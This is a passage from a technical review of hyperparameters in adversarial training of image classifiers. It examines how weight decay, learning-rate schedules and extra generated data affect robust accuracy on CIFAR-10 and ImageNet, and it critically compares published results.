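Substituting $\lambda_t$ into the usual penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ gives $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\nabla L\|\,\|\theta\|$. Ghiasi and colleagues reason that this penalty shrinks in flat regions of the loss, where the gradient is small, and grows in steep ones, which should keep the network from settling into sharp minima and overfitting early.

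### The sweep of fixed values and the reported gains

To make the comparison fair, Ghiasi and colleagues also tuned the fixed weight decay. They trained a WRN-28-10 with PGD-7 for 200 epochs, with a cosine learning-rate schedule from 0.1 to 0, and held out 10% of the training images. They tried 17 fixed values from 5e-5 to 5e-3, each a third larger than the one before, and nine values of $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.04. In each run they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the held-out images under a three-step PGD attack.

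With small fixed values of weight decay, robust accuracy on the held-out images rose and then fell during training. Large values prevented the fall but also kept the network from fitting the training images. The best value for CIFAR-10 was 8.9e-4, nearly twice the usual 5e-4, but even with this value the held-out loss rose late in training. With no fixed value in the sweep did the network both fit the data well and avoid robust overfitting.

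Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other datasets, switching to a ResNet-18 for three of them (SVHN, FashionMNIST and Flowers). The table lists the best network of each kind.

| Dataset | Best fixed weight decay | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, adaptive | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9e-4 | 45.19 | 50.03 | 4.84 | +2.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5e-4 | 22.53 | 27.15 | 4.62 | +1.24 |
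| Tiny ImageNet | 2.1e-3 | 16.73 | 19.74 | 3.01 | +0.59 |
| SVHN | 5e-7 | 44.16 | 47.10 | 2.94 | +1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | 8.9e-4 | 78.73 | 79.24 | 0.51 | +1.46 |
| Flowers | 5e-3 | 32.35 | 39.22 | 6.87 | −0.59 |

The text of the paper gives the CIFAR-100 gain as 5.08 points, but the accuracies differ by 4.62, which matches the reported relative improvement of 20.5%. The fixed baseline for Flowers is at the upper edge of the range of 17 values, so a larger value might have done better. The best fixed value for SVHN is 100 times smaller than the lower edge, so the search there must have gone beyond the stated range.

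The networks trained with adaptive weight decay had much smaller weights, with a norm of 7.1 on CIFAR-10 against 35.6 for the best fixed weight decay. On four of the six datasets they also reached a lower value of the fixed-decay objective (cross-entropy plus the usual L2 penalty), although they were not trained to minimise it. In those cases, training with a fixed weight decay evidently stopped well short of the minimum of its own objective.

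The gain depends on how much robust overfitting there is to remove. When Ghiasi and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation limit, the gain rose from 0.5 points at 2/255 to 2.3 at 4/255, 3.7 at 6/255 and 4.9 at 8/255. They state that the method works best when a network overfits, and that $\rho$ still needs tuning for each dataset and architecture.

In a CIFAR-100 experiment, Ghiasi and colleagues replaced SGD with ASAM, an optimiser that seeks weights whose loss rises little under small changes, and the best fixed weight decay they found rose more than fivefold. The best value under SGD, 5e-4, gave 22.55% accuracy under AutoAttack when used with ASAM, while a new search found that 2.8e-3 gave 26.38%. Adaptive weight decay, with the same $\rho$ as before, reached 29.54%, which is 7.0 points above the old fixed value and 3.2 points above the new one.

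### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Ghiasi and colleagues also claim that adaptive weight decay makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. Their evidence is clean accuracy after ordinary training. They trained a WRN-28-10 at four learning rates, with five networks per setting. They held the fixed weight decay at 5e-4 and $\rho$ at 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for CIFAR-100.

| Learning rate | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
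|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.1 | 93.1 | 7.9 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 0.001 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

The largest difference, 70 points on CIFAR-100, occurred at a learning rate of 1.0, where training with the fixed value collapsed. The two methods did equally well at 0.1, and the adaptive method led by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 0.01. Both did badly at 0.001, so the adaptive method protects much better against a learning rate that is too high than against one that is far too low.

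The comparison also favours the adaptive method, because the fixed weight decay stayed at 5e-4 for every learning rate. In a separate grid search on a ResNet-32, Ghiasi and colleagues found that the best learning rate and the best weight decay depend on each other. A fixed weight decay tuned for each learning rate would probably have lost less accuracy. They did not measure robust accuracy at different learning rates, so the claim is untested for adversarial training.

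### How strong the tuned baseline was

Ghiasi and colleagues' adaptive weight decay raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.84 points, from 45.19% to 50.03%, but 45.19% is low for this network. Gowal and colleagues' plain WRN-28-10 baseline averaged 50.80% over ten runs, higher than the result with adaptive weight decay. The two evaluations used different attacks, but these seem to give similar scores. One published model got 53.38% under Gowal and colleagues' attacks and 53.42% in the AutoAttack ranking.

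The schedule is probably the largest cause of the 5.6-point gap between the baselines. Gowal and colleagues also trained their network with a cosine schedule that, like Ghiasi and colleagues', lowers the learning rate from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs. The network scored 47.49%, 3.3 points less than with the piecewise schedule. (With an exponentially decaying schedule, it scored 47.73%.) If the difference is similar in Ghiasi and colleagues' setup, the cosine schedule explains more than half of the gap.

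Several other differences also lower Ghiasi and colleagues' baseline:

- They trained on 45,000 images, and Gowal and colleagues held out only 1,024.
- They used seven attack steps in training, and Gowal and colleagues used ten. In Gowal and colleagues' own tests, eight steps cost 0.75 points and four steps cost 2.9.
- They chose checkpoints with a three-step attack, and Gowal and colleagues used 40 steps. A weak attack may favour late checkpoints with high clean accuracy and less robustness.

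These differences prevent a direct comparison, and they apply to both the adaptive and the fixed networks. Adaptive weight decay reached 50.03% robust accuracy with fewer training images, a weaker training attack and a schedule that works poorly for PGD-AT. Its clean accuracy was also 2.2 points higher than that of Gowal and colleagues' baseline. The results still show that most of the reported gain comes from reversing a drop in robust accuracy that a piecewise schedule with early stopping largely avoids.

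The same problem appears in comparisons of training length. The table combines runs from Gowal and colleagues and from Ghiasi and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues used the piecewise schedule with a weight decay of 5e-4, while Ghiasi and colleagues used the cosine schedule and searched again for the best fixed weight decay at each length. All results are robust accuracies of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

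| Epochs | Piecewise, fixed decay (Gowal and colleagues) | Cosine, best fixed decay (Ghiasi and colleagues) | Cosine, adaptive decay (Ghiasi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 49.89 | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| 200 | 50.80 | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| 300 | – | 44.5 | 48.8 |
| 400 | 50.16 | – | – |

With the piecewise schedule, robust accuracy improved up to 200 epochs. With the cosine schedule and a fixed weight decay, it fell steadily from 50 epochs onwards, despite early stopping. At 50 epochs the cosine network was the better of the two fixed-decay networks, and the adaptive method added only 1.5 points to it. Comparing the schedules at 200 epochs would therefore be misleading about short runs, and the adaptive method's gain depends on the training length, which is not part of the method.

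Adaptive weight decay scored 51.2% after 100 epochs, slightly more than Gowal and colleagues' best result in the table, with half the training. Ghiasi and colleagues do not report a CIFAR-10 run that combines adaptive weight decay with the piecewise schedule. Such a run would show whether the method does more than make a smooth schedule safe.

The tuned baseline also shows how flat and noisy such a sweep can be. Three tables in the paper report the best fixed weight decay for what appears to be the same 200-epoch set-up on CIFAR-10. One gives 8.9e-4 with 45.19%, and the other two give 1.58e-3, with 45.7% and 44.7%. The best fixed value for CIFAR-100 varied tenfold across training lengths, from 2.8e-3 at 100 epochs to 2.8e-4 at 300. Weight decay thus has to be tuned together with the length of the schedule, at least for cosine schedules. (The adaptive results for CIFAR-100 at 200 and 300 epochs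 are identical under every attack, probably through a copying error.)

### Searches over many settings

The largest hyperparameter search in adversarial training varied neither weight decay nor the learning-rate schedule. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) trained 19,208 configurations, using about 50,000 GPU hours. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for at most 16 epochs. Most runs began with ordinary training and then switched to adversarial training, and the rest used only one of the two. The nine hyperparameters were the learning rate, momentum and batch size in each of the two phases, the step size of the attack, the share of training that was adversarial, and the share of perturbed images in each batch.

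Mendes and colleagues mainly asked whether the two phases should share a learning rate, momentum and batch size. Using separate values increases the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. Their abstract reports that separate settings cut clean error by up to 80% and error on perturbed images by up to 43%, but these are the largest reductions over many possible starting points. When they compared the best shared configuration with the best separate one, the geometric mean of the reductions was 9% for clean error and 5% for error on perturbed images. These percentages are relative, so a 5% reduction would lower an error of 50% to 47.5%.

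Even these averages somewhat overstate the improvement. The larger set of combinations contains the smaller one, so its best result cannot be worse, and picking the best of eight times as many noisy runs yields some improvement by chance. A real improvement is still plausible, because the configurations that improved most used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase, which fits the idea that a network already trained on clean images needs only small adjustments.

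Mendes and colleagues also found that results with five or ten attack steps had correlations above 80% with results from 20 steps, so a search can rank configurations with the weaker attack and use 20 steps only for the best candidates. Adding the number of attack steps to an existing search method made it up to 2.1 times faster. Single-step training was less reliable for ranking configurations, with correlations as low as 53%.

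Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, mapped a much smaller space in more detail. They varied only the training perturbation limit and the fraction of perturbed images in each batch. On both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN, they trained ten networks for each of 50 combinations and averaged the results. The best region differed between the datasets, and the SVHN surface had several separate peaks. They concluded that no single setting works everywhere. Some of the smaller peaks could be artefacts, because the plotted surface interpolates 50 measured points onto a grid of 900.

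Searching for robust accuracy alone can lead to a poor choice of settings. On SVHN, one setting had a robust accuracy of 40.0% and a clean accuracy of 70.9%. Duesterwald and colleagues found another by allowing clean accuracy to fall at most 14 points below that of ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 38.3%, which is 1.7 points lower, and its clean accuracy was 85.6%, which is 14.7 points higher.

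Searches that do include weight decay are smaller. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) covers robust training methods that widen the margin between an image and the decision boundary. Its sweep covered batch sizes from 64 to 512, learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and weight decays of 2e-4, 5e-4 and 1e-3. Validation accuracy was highest at weight decay 5e-4 and learning rate 0.1 with 128 images per batch, the same combination as Pang and colleagues' default. The sweep did not vary the schedule or include learning rates above 0.1.

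*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) jointly tuned learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size against two weaker kinds of attacker, one that crafts perturbations on a different network and one that can only query the target. The recommended settings were far less uniform. Weight decay ranged from 2.6e-6 to 5e-3 across a single network and three kinds of ensemble, and the lowest learning rate (0.0017) came with the highest weight decay. For the single network, a weight decay of 4e-6 gave 41% accuracy against perturbations from other networks, while 1e-4 gave 1%. The tuned networks had clean accuracies of up to 95% and almost no resistance to such perturbations at the usual weight decay, so these results are only indirect evidence about PGD-AT.

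## Extra data, ImageNet and vision transformers

Nearly all the experiments so far trained convolutional networks on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. These networks are sensitive to the schedule largely because of robust overfitting, which tends to be milder with more training images. The best schedule may therefore differ with extra data, or on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. The best weight decay is harder to predict, because work on ImageNet often uses other kinds of network and a different optimiser.

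### The best schedule with extra images

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 100 epochs. They halved the learning rate every epoch after epoch 75, whereas the original TRADES schedule cuts it tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. The rate fell from 0.1 to below 0.001 in seven epochs, and by epoch 85 it was so low that the network had almost stopped changing. They call this an early-stopped version of the original schedule because it passes quickly through the low learning rates.

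On CIFAR-10 alone, this schedule worked better than the original or a cosine schedule. When Wu and colleagues added 500,000 images, overfitting was much less severe and the cosine schedule worked best. They report no accuracies for either result.

The change makes sense if a low learning rate improves robust accuracy on new images, by removing the noise of large updates, but eventually harms it, by letting the network fit the particular perturbed images in the training set. With 50,000 images the harm soon outweighs the benefit, so a good schedule lowers the rate quickly and then ends training. With ten times as many images, the network sees each one less often and what it learns is more likely to generalize, so it can train for many epochs at gradually falling rates, as a cosine schedule requires.

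*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports results that fit this explanation. They generated extra CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, and trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs on different amounts of them. Every run used a cyclic learning-rate schedule with cosine decay. In the table, an epoch is 50,000 images, 30% of them original in runs that use generated images. The second column follows from that mixture.

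| Generated images | Times the network sees each one | Epoch of best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 |

Without generated images, the network got worse over the last three quarters of the schedule, and the final checkpoint was nine points below the best one. With 500,000 or more generated images, the final checkpoint was the best.

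The run without generated images also overfitted early, while the learning rate was still high. Wang, Pang and colleagues give an initial rate of 0.2, and a cosine curve starting there falls only to about 0.18 by epoch 91. Overfitting at such a high rate conflicts with Rice and colleagues' suggestion that it starts once the rate drops below a threshold. Weight averaging may explain the difference, since Wang, Pang and colleagues used it throughout and it can act like a cut in the learning rate.

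Extra data also reverses the effect of longer training. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final AutoAttack accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

These runs all used the same type of schedule, so they do not show that cosine beats piecewise with extra data. A comparison across two studies suggests that the two schedules are then about equal. Carmon and colleagues, who collected the 500,000 images in 2019, used TRADES with a cosine schedule. Gowal and colleagues trained the same type of network with TRADES on the same images, but with a piecewise schedule. Their model reached 59.45% robust accuracy, against 59.47% for Carmon and colleagues' model under the same attacks. On CIFAR-10 alone, Gowal and colleagues'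 cosine schedule had been 3.3 points worse than their piecewise one. The similar results may be partly luck, because the two codebases differ in other ways, but they suggest that extra data mainly removes the disadvantage of a smooth schedule.

### Settings of the strongest models trained on generated images

Wang, Pang and colleagues' best model, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights, reached 70.69% under AutoAttack and 93.25% on clean images after 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. They trained it using SGD with Nesterov momentum, a weight decay of 5e-4 and the cyclic schedule. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used the same weight decay and type of schedule and reached 74% under AutoAttack with 300 million generated images.

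These results show that a weight decay of 5e-4 and a cosine-shaped learning-rate decline are enough to reach 70% to 74% robust accuracy. They do not show that either setting is necessary or optimal, because that would require changing one setting while keeping the rest fixed. Wang, Pang and colleagues ran such ablations for batch size, label smoothing and the TRADES coefficient $\beta$, but not for weight decay or the schedule. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size at each dataset size. The two teams' agreement on 5e-4 is not independent evidence, since the later team took its training approach from the earlier one.

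Networks trained with the same value of 5e-4 also received very different amounts of decay. Bartoldson and colleagues' search led to a peak learning rate of 0.3 for datasets of up to 10 million images, 0.2 for larger ones up to 200 million, and 0.1 for 300 million. In most of their runs the network saw each image only once, so training on 5 million images takes about 4,900 updates at a batch size of 1,024, and training on 100 million takes about 48,800 at 2,048. The longer run applies nearly seven times as much weight decay in total, even with its lower learning rate. But the decay at each update is three times weaker at a peak of 0.1 than at 0.3. Searching over learning rates at a fixed $\lambda$ therefore also varies the decay strength, and the search cannot separate the two effects.

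Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 5 million generated images and raised the batch size from 128 to 2,048 while keeping the initial learning rate fixed. This cut the number of updates per epoch, and so the amount of weight decay applied per epoch, by a factor of 16, yet AutoAttack accuracy rose from 63.90% to 65.50%. In Pang and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 alone, by contrast, a fourfold increase in batch size at a fixed learning rate lowered the PGD-10 accuracy of a WRN-34-10 by 6.4 points.

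If weaker decay caused that loss, plentiful data seems to make strong decay less necessary. But larger batches also make the gradient less noisy, which may help more when there is little overfitting to prevent. The test also does not entirely match the rest of the paper, which reports 64.05% and 64.25% for what look like the same settings as the 65.21% run at a batch size of 512. More direct evidence suggests that strong decay matters more with extra data. When Gowal and colleagues lowered weight decay from 5e-4 to 1e-4, they lost 1.0 point with extra data and almost nothing without it.

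### Weight decay values for AdamW and SGD

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, using attention layers that let each patch draw on information from the others. These networks are usually trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.05. This is a hundred times the usual value for SGD on CIFAR-10, but the decay is not necessarily a hundred times stronger.

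One reason is the learning rate. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005 and, in their final recipe, a weight decay of 0.5. Decay alone then shrinks the weights by a fraction of $0.0005 \times 0.5 = 2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ per update. This is half the shrinkage in the usual SGD recipe, even though $\lambda$ is a thousand times larger. At the more usual $\lambda = 0.05$, the shrinkage is a twentieth of that in the SGD recipe.

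Matching the pull per update would still not make the two optimisers equivalent, because they treat the gradient of the loss differently. Suppose that a weight $\theta$ has settled where the loss and decay cancel. For SGD and AdamW respectively, this means

$$\lambda\,\theta = -\nabla L \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,\theta = -\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. If the loss is multiplied by ten, the gradient in the first equation grows tenfold, so the same $\lambda$ becomes weaker relative to the loss. In the second equation the factor cancels. The ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ is close to 1 in size when the gradient keeps the same sign and size, and close to 0 when it fluctuates around zero. A weight decay of 0.5 therefore limits a settled weight to a size of about 2, however large the loss, and 0.05 limits it to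 about 20. SGD has no such fixed limit. Even two AdamW values are comparable only if the learning rates and numbers of updates are similar.

### Tests of weight decay on ImageNet

Debenedetti and colleagues ran an ablation on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with XCiT-N12, a vision transformer with only 3 million weights. The perturbation limit was 4/255, and they tested with the first attack in AutoAttack. Across seven values of weight decay, robust accuracy ranged from 38.66% to 42.02%. Weight decay also affected clean accuracy, which ranged from 66.28% to 68.78%. A weight decay of 0.5 gave the best result on both measures, and the second-best robust accuracy was 40.88%. They kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a one-step attack on the test set, which slightly inflates all the results.

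They then added their changes one at a time on all 1,000 classes, using the larger XCiT-S12 and the full AutoAttack. Raising the perturbation limit gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.7 points of robust accuracy. Replacing heavy data augmentation (strong random alterations of the training images, such as mixing two of them) with light augmentation added 9.4. Raising weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 then added 3.0 points of robust accuracy and 0.6 of clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues found a gain of about the same size for TRADES with a 2.5-fold increase in SGD's weight decay, from 2e-4 to 5e-4, compared with the tenfold increase here. Ordinary training seems less sensitive to weight decay, though over a narrower range. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) reports that a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy stayed between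 74.2% and 74.7% as weight decay rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

Debenedetti and colleagues' weight decay of 0.5 does not suit every network. PoolFormer-M12, which replaces attention with averaging, collapsed during training at that value, so they trained it at 0.05. Their recipe also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a second transformer, DeiT-S, by 5.2 points, but that comparison changed the augmentation, the warm-up of the perturbation limit and the weight decay together, so it is weak evidence about the effect of weight decay.

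Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, got the opposite result. They tested three values on a vision transformer, ViT-S, and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T. In both models, a few convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem, replaced the step that cuts the image into patches. The table compares their robust accuracies with those of Debenedetti and colleagues, who also used a perturbation limit of 4/255.

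| Network | Decay 0.005 | Decay 0.05 | Decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | – | 38.78 | 41.78 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem (Singh and colleagues) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem (Singh and colleagues) | 47.2 | 47.5 | 27.5 |

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, cutting weight decay tenfold from the default of 0.05 changed robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points, but raising it tenfold lowered robust accuracy by 6.8 points for ViT-S and 20 points for ConvNeXt-T. They conclude in the main text that varying weight decay around the default has no impact on robustness, which is true only below the default.

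The type of network probably does not explain the conflict, because Debenedetti and colleagues trained a standard ConvNeXt-T with weight decay of 0.5 and reached 44.44%. Differences in the training recipes may explain it instead. Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random weights for 110 epochs with light augmentation, while Singh and colleagues started from networks already trained on clean images and trained for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation. Heavy augmentation and weight decay both restrain overfitting, so a network trained with one may need less of the other. Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest that strong decay helped because they had removed heavy augmentation. Strong decay may also damage a pre-trained network by shrinking weights that ordinary training had left larger.

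Neither study tested these explanations by varying weight decay under both kinds of augmentation or from both starting points. The learning rate could contribute too, since it and $\lambda$ together determine how much AdamW shrinks the weights at each step.

*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* supports the idea that weight decay matters less where there is little overfitting. It tested FreeAT with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where fixed weight decay did not lead to overfitting. When both were tuned, adaptive and fixed weight decay performed about equally well. On CIFAR-10, where the fixed baseline overfitted badly, adaptive weight decay was 4.8 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

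### Training length on ImageNet

Debenedetti and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both used a short learning-rate warmup followed by cosine decay. Neither group compared this with other schedule shapes, so their results show only that it works. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, lengthening training from 50 to 300 epochs, with the peak learning rate at epoch 20, raised the robust accuracy of all six networks by 2.0 to 5.7 points and their clean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.5 points. The vision transformers and the ConvNeXt variant that most resembles them gained more than the standard ConvNeXt-T.

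Longer training helped on ImageNet, which in this respect resembles CIFAR-10 with generated images more than CIFAR-10 alone. Robust overfitting can still occur on ImageNet, as Rice and colleagues' ResNet-50 run showed. Singh and colleagues selected checkpoints by robust accuracy, so their gains do not rule out some decline late in the 300 epochs.

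## How standard training responds to the same settings

Researchers often say that adversarial training is more sensitive to its settings than standard training, which uses unaltered images. As a control, Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with different values of weight decay, and all the networks ended at a similar clean accuracy. They published the results as learning curves, so the exact differences are unknown.

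They concluded that, in both kinds of training, robustness is harder to achieve than clean accuracy and more sensitive to training settings. But they reported only clean accuracy for the standard-training control, so the conclusion lacks robustness data for standard training.

### A sensitive procedure or a sensitive measure

Adversarial training may be more sensitive to weight decay than standard training, so that a poor value does more damage when a network trains on perturbed images. This is easily confused with a different claim, that robust accuracy is a sensitive measure and would vary widely with weight decay however the network was trained.

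Pang and colleagues' adversarial runs favour the second claim. On the WRN-34-10, the higher weight decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points but clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. If a low weight decay harmed adversarial training in general, clean accuracy should have suffered too, since it was far enough below 100% for a difference to show.

But standard training minimises the loss on clean images, while adversarial training minimises it on perturbed ones. When each is measured by its own target, adversarial training is clearly more sensitive. Choosing between the claims requires the robust accuracy of standard networks at several values of weight decay, which is missing.

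Filling the gap would require a test with a perturbation limit below the usual 8/255 or an attacker weaker than PGD. Standard networks have almost no robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255, so their scores would stay near zero whatever the weight decay or learning-rate schedule.

### Standard networks under small perturbations

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested standard networks with PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.03. They normalised the images to unit variance, so the limit is probably about 2/255 on the usual pixel scale. Such a small limit would explain why their networks kept some robust accuracy.

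Their main experiment added batch normalisation to networks that were not adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of VGG8, a plain eight-layer convolutional network, from 87.9% to 88.7% and lowered its PGD accuracy from 52.9% to 35.7%. On a WRN-28-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points and PGD accuracy fell by 5.4. In both networks, robust accuracy changed far more than clean accuracy.

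The first VGG8 networks trained for 150 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01. A second set trained for up to 350 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 150 and 250. Without batch normalisation, the longer schedule added 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.7 points of PGD accuracy. With batch normalisation, the gains were 1.8 and 4.9 points, though those networks also started at a higher rate of 0.1. Robust accuracy therefore rose about two to three times as much as clean accuracy, a much smaller ratio than in Pang and colleagues' weight decay runs.

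### Transfer attacks and query attacks

Another way to get scores above zero is to limit what the attacker knows. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame considered two attacks in which the attacker cannot see the network's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains substitute networks, called surrogates, and crafts perturbations on them that may also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly sends altered images to the target and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation.

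They trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images for up to 200 epochs with a cosine schedule and early stopping. The default settings were a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay 5e-4, momentum 0.9 and batch size 128, and they varied one setting at a time. The transfer attack used ten surrogates of various designs, all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries, a tenth as many as AutoAttack uses. Both attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ran on 1,000 test images. The table gives percentages for a single network, averaged over three runs.

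| Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

Lower learning rates made models more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, though the effect on transfer attacks was weaker. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, while clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

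### The smoothness argument

Zimmer and Karame attribute both trends to curvature. With a high learning rate, the steps are too large for training to settle in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. In flat minima, the loss also tends to vary smoothly as the image changes. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Zimmer and Karame found that curvature with respect to the image grew as the learning rate fell.

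For query attacks, they rely on an earlier bound on the size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the network's decision:

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here $c$ is the rise in loss needed to change the decision, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and $\sigma$ is the largest curvature. With $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 10$, the guaranteed distance to a change of decision is 0.1 if the loss has no curvature and 0.05 if $\sigma = 25$. Smoother networks are therefore harder to fool, at least if the gradient stays the same size.

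The argument for transfer attacks is weaker. It uses an upper bound on the probability that a perturbation fools both networks, in which the target's contribution is

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\epsilon^2}$$

where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $\ell_{\min}$ is its smallest loss on any wrong label, $B$ is the largest size of its gradient, and $S$ measures how closely its gradients align with the surrogate's. Zimmer and Karame's proposition is that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. But raising $\sigma$ on its own makes the denominator smaller, so the bound rises. A fall has to come from another term, and the natural candidate is $S$. Their measurements support this: the median similarity between the gradients of surrogate and target was about 0.25 at high learning rates and approached zero at low ones.

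If so, a low learning rate protects a network by making it unlike the surrogates. That robustness is fragile, because an attacker who also trained surrogates at a low rate might regain much of the lost attack success. The low-rate network is also easy to fool with queries. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it kept 48% accuracy under the transfer attack but only 13% under an attack with 500 queries. Its accuracy against an attacker with full access can therefore be at most 13%.

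### What the 64% and 28% measure

Zimmer and Karame report that lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, and that higher ones improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28 percentage points. Both figures compare settings far apart in the sweep, and both come from ensembles that average the outputs of several networks, each trained on a separate share of the data.

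With three networks, accuracy under the transfer attack was 2% at learning rates of 0.2 and 0.4 and 66% at 0.001, a difference of 64 points. The 0.001 rate was also 59 points better than the default rate, which gave 7%, but it reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 83%.

The same ensemble's accuracy under the query attack rose from 20% at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 48% at the default of 0.1, and was slightly lower at higher rates. The 28-point difference is therefore the loss from using a very low rate, which also lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. Only larger ensembles gained from rates above the default. With seven networks, for example, a rate of 0.4 gave 48%, compared with 41% at 0.1.

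### Weight decay in the same study

The weight decay sweep comes closest to filling the gap in Pang and colleagues' control. The table gives percentages for a single network and the three-network ensemble.

| Weight decay | Single, clean | Single, transfer | Single, query | Ensemble, clean | Ensemble, transfer | Ensemble, query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4e-6 | 87 | 41 | 26 | 83 | 62 | 30 |
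| 1e-4 | 94 | 1 | 32 | 89 | 53 | 41 |
| 2e-4 | 94 | 0 | 32 | 91 | 35 | 44 |
| 5e-4 | 95 | 0 | 28 | 92 | 6 | 46 |
| 1e-3 | 95 | 0 | 29 | 92 | 1 | 43 |
| 1e-2 | 79 | 11 | 16 | 86 | 7 | 32 |

Over the range that matters in adversarial training, from 1e-4 to 5e-4, the single network's scores hardly changed. Its transfer score was already as low as it could go, and its query score fell by four points. That fall means little, because the default settings appear in all four of the study's sweeps and gave query scores of 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%.

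As weight decay rose over the same range, the ensemble's accuracy under the transfer attack fell from 53% to 6%, while its clean accuracy rose by three points and its query score by five. So robust accuracy can depend heavily on weight decay without any adversarial training, which supports the claim about the measure. However, the drop under the transfer attack is the reverse of Pang and colleagues' result. It also comes from networks trained on only about 13,000 images each, and from an attack whose success depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the target.

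Even after tuning, standard training produced less robust networks than adversarial training. After a search over all four settings, the best single network reached 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack, with a clean accuracy of 87%. Adversarially trained networks from earlier work reached 69% under the transfer attack and 68% under the query attack, with a clean accuracy of 86%.

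### Weight decay as a defence in 2018

Weight decay had an earlier career as a possible defence in its own right. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that it was the sounder of the two methods. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier with weights $w$. Its score for an image equals $\|w\|\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the image's signed distance from the decision boundary. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the usual loss and the loss under worst-case perturbations of Euclidean size $\epsilon$ are

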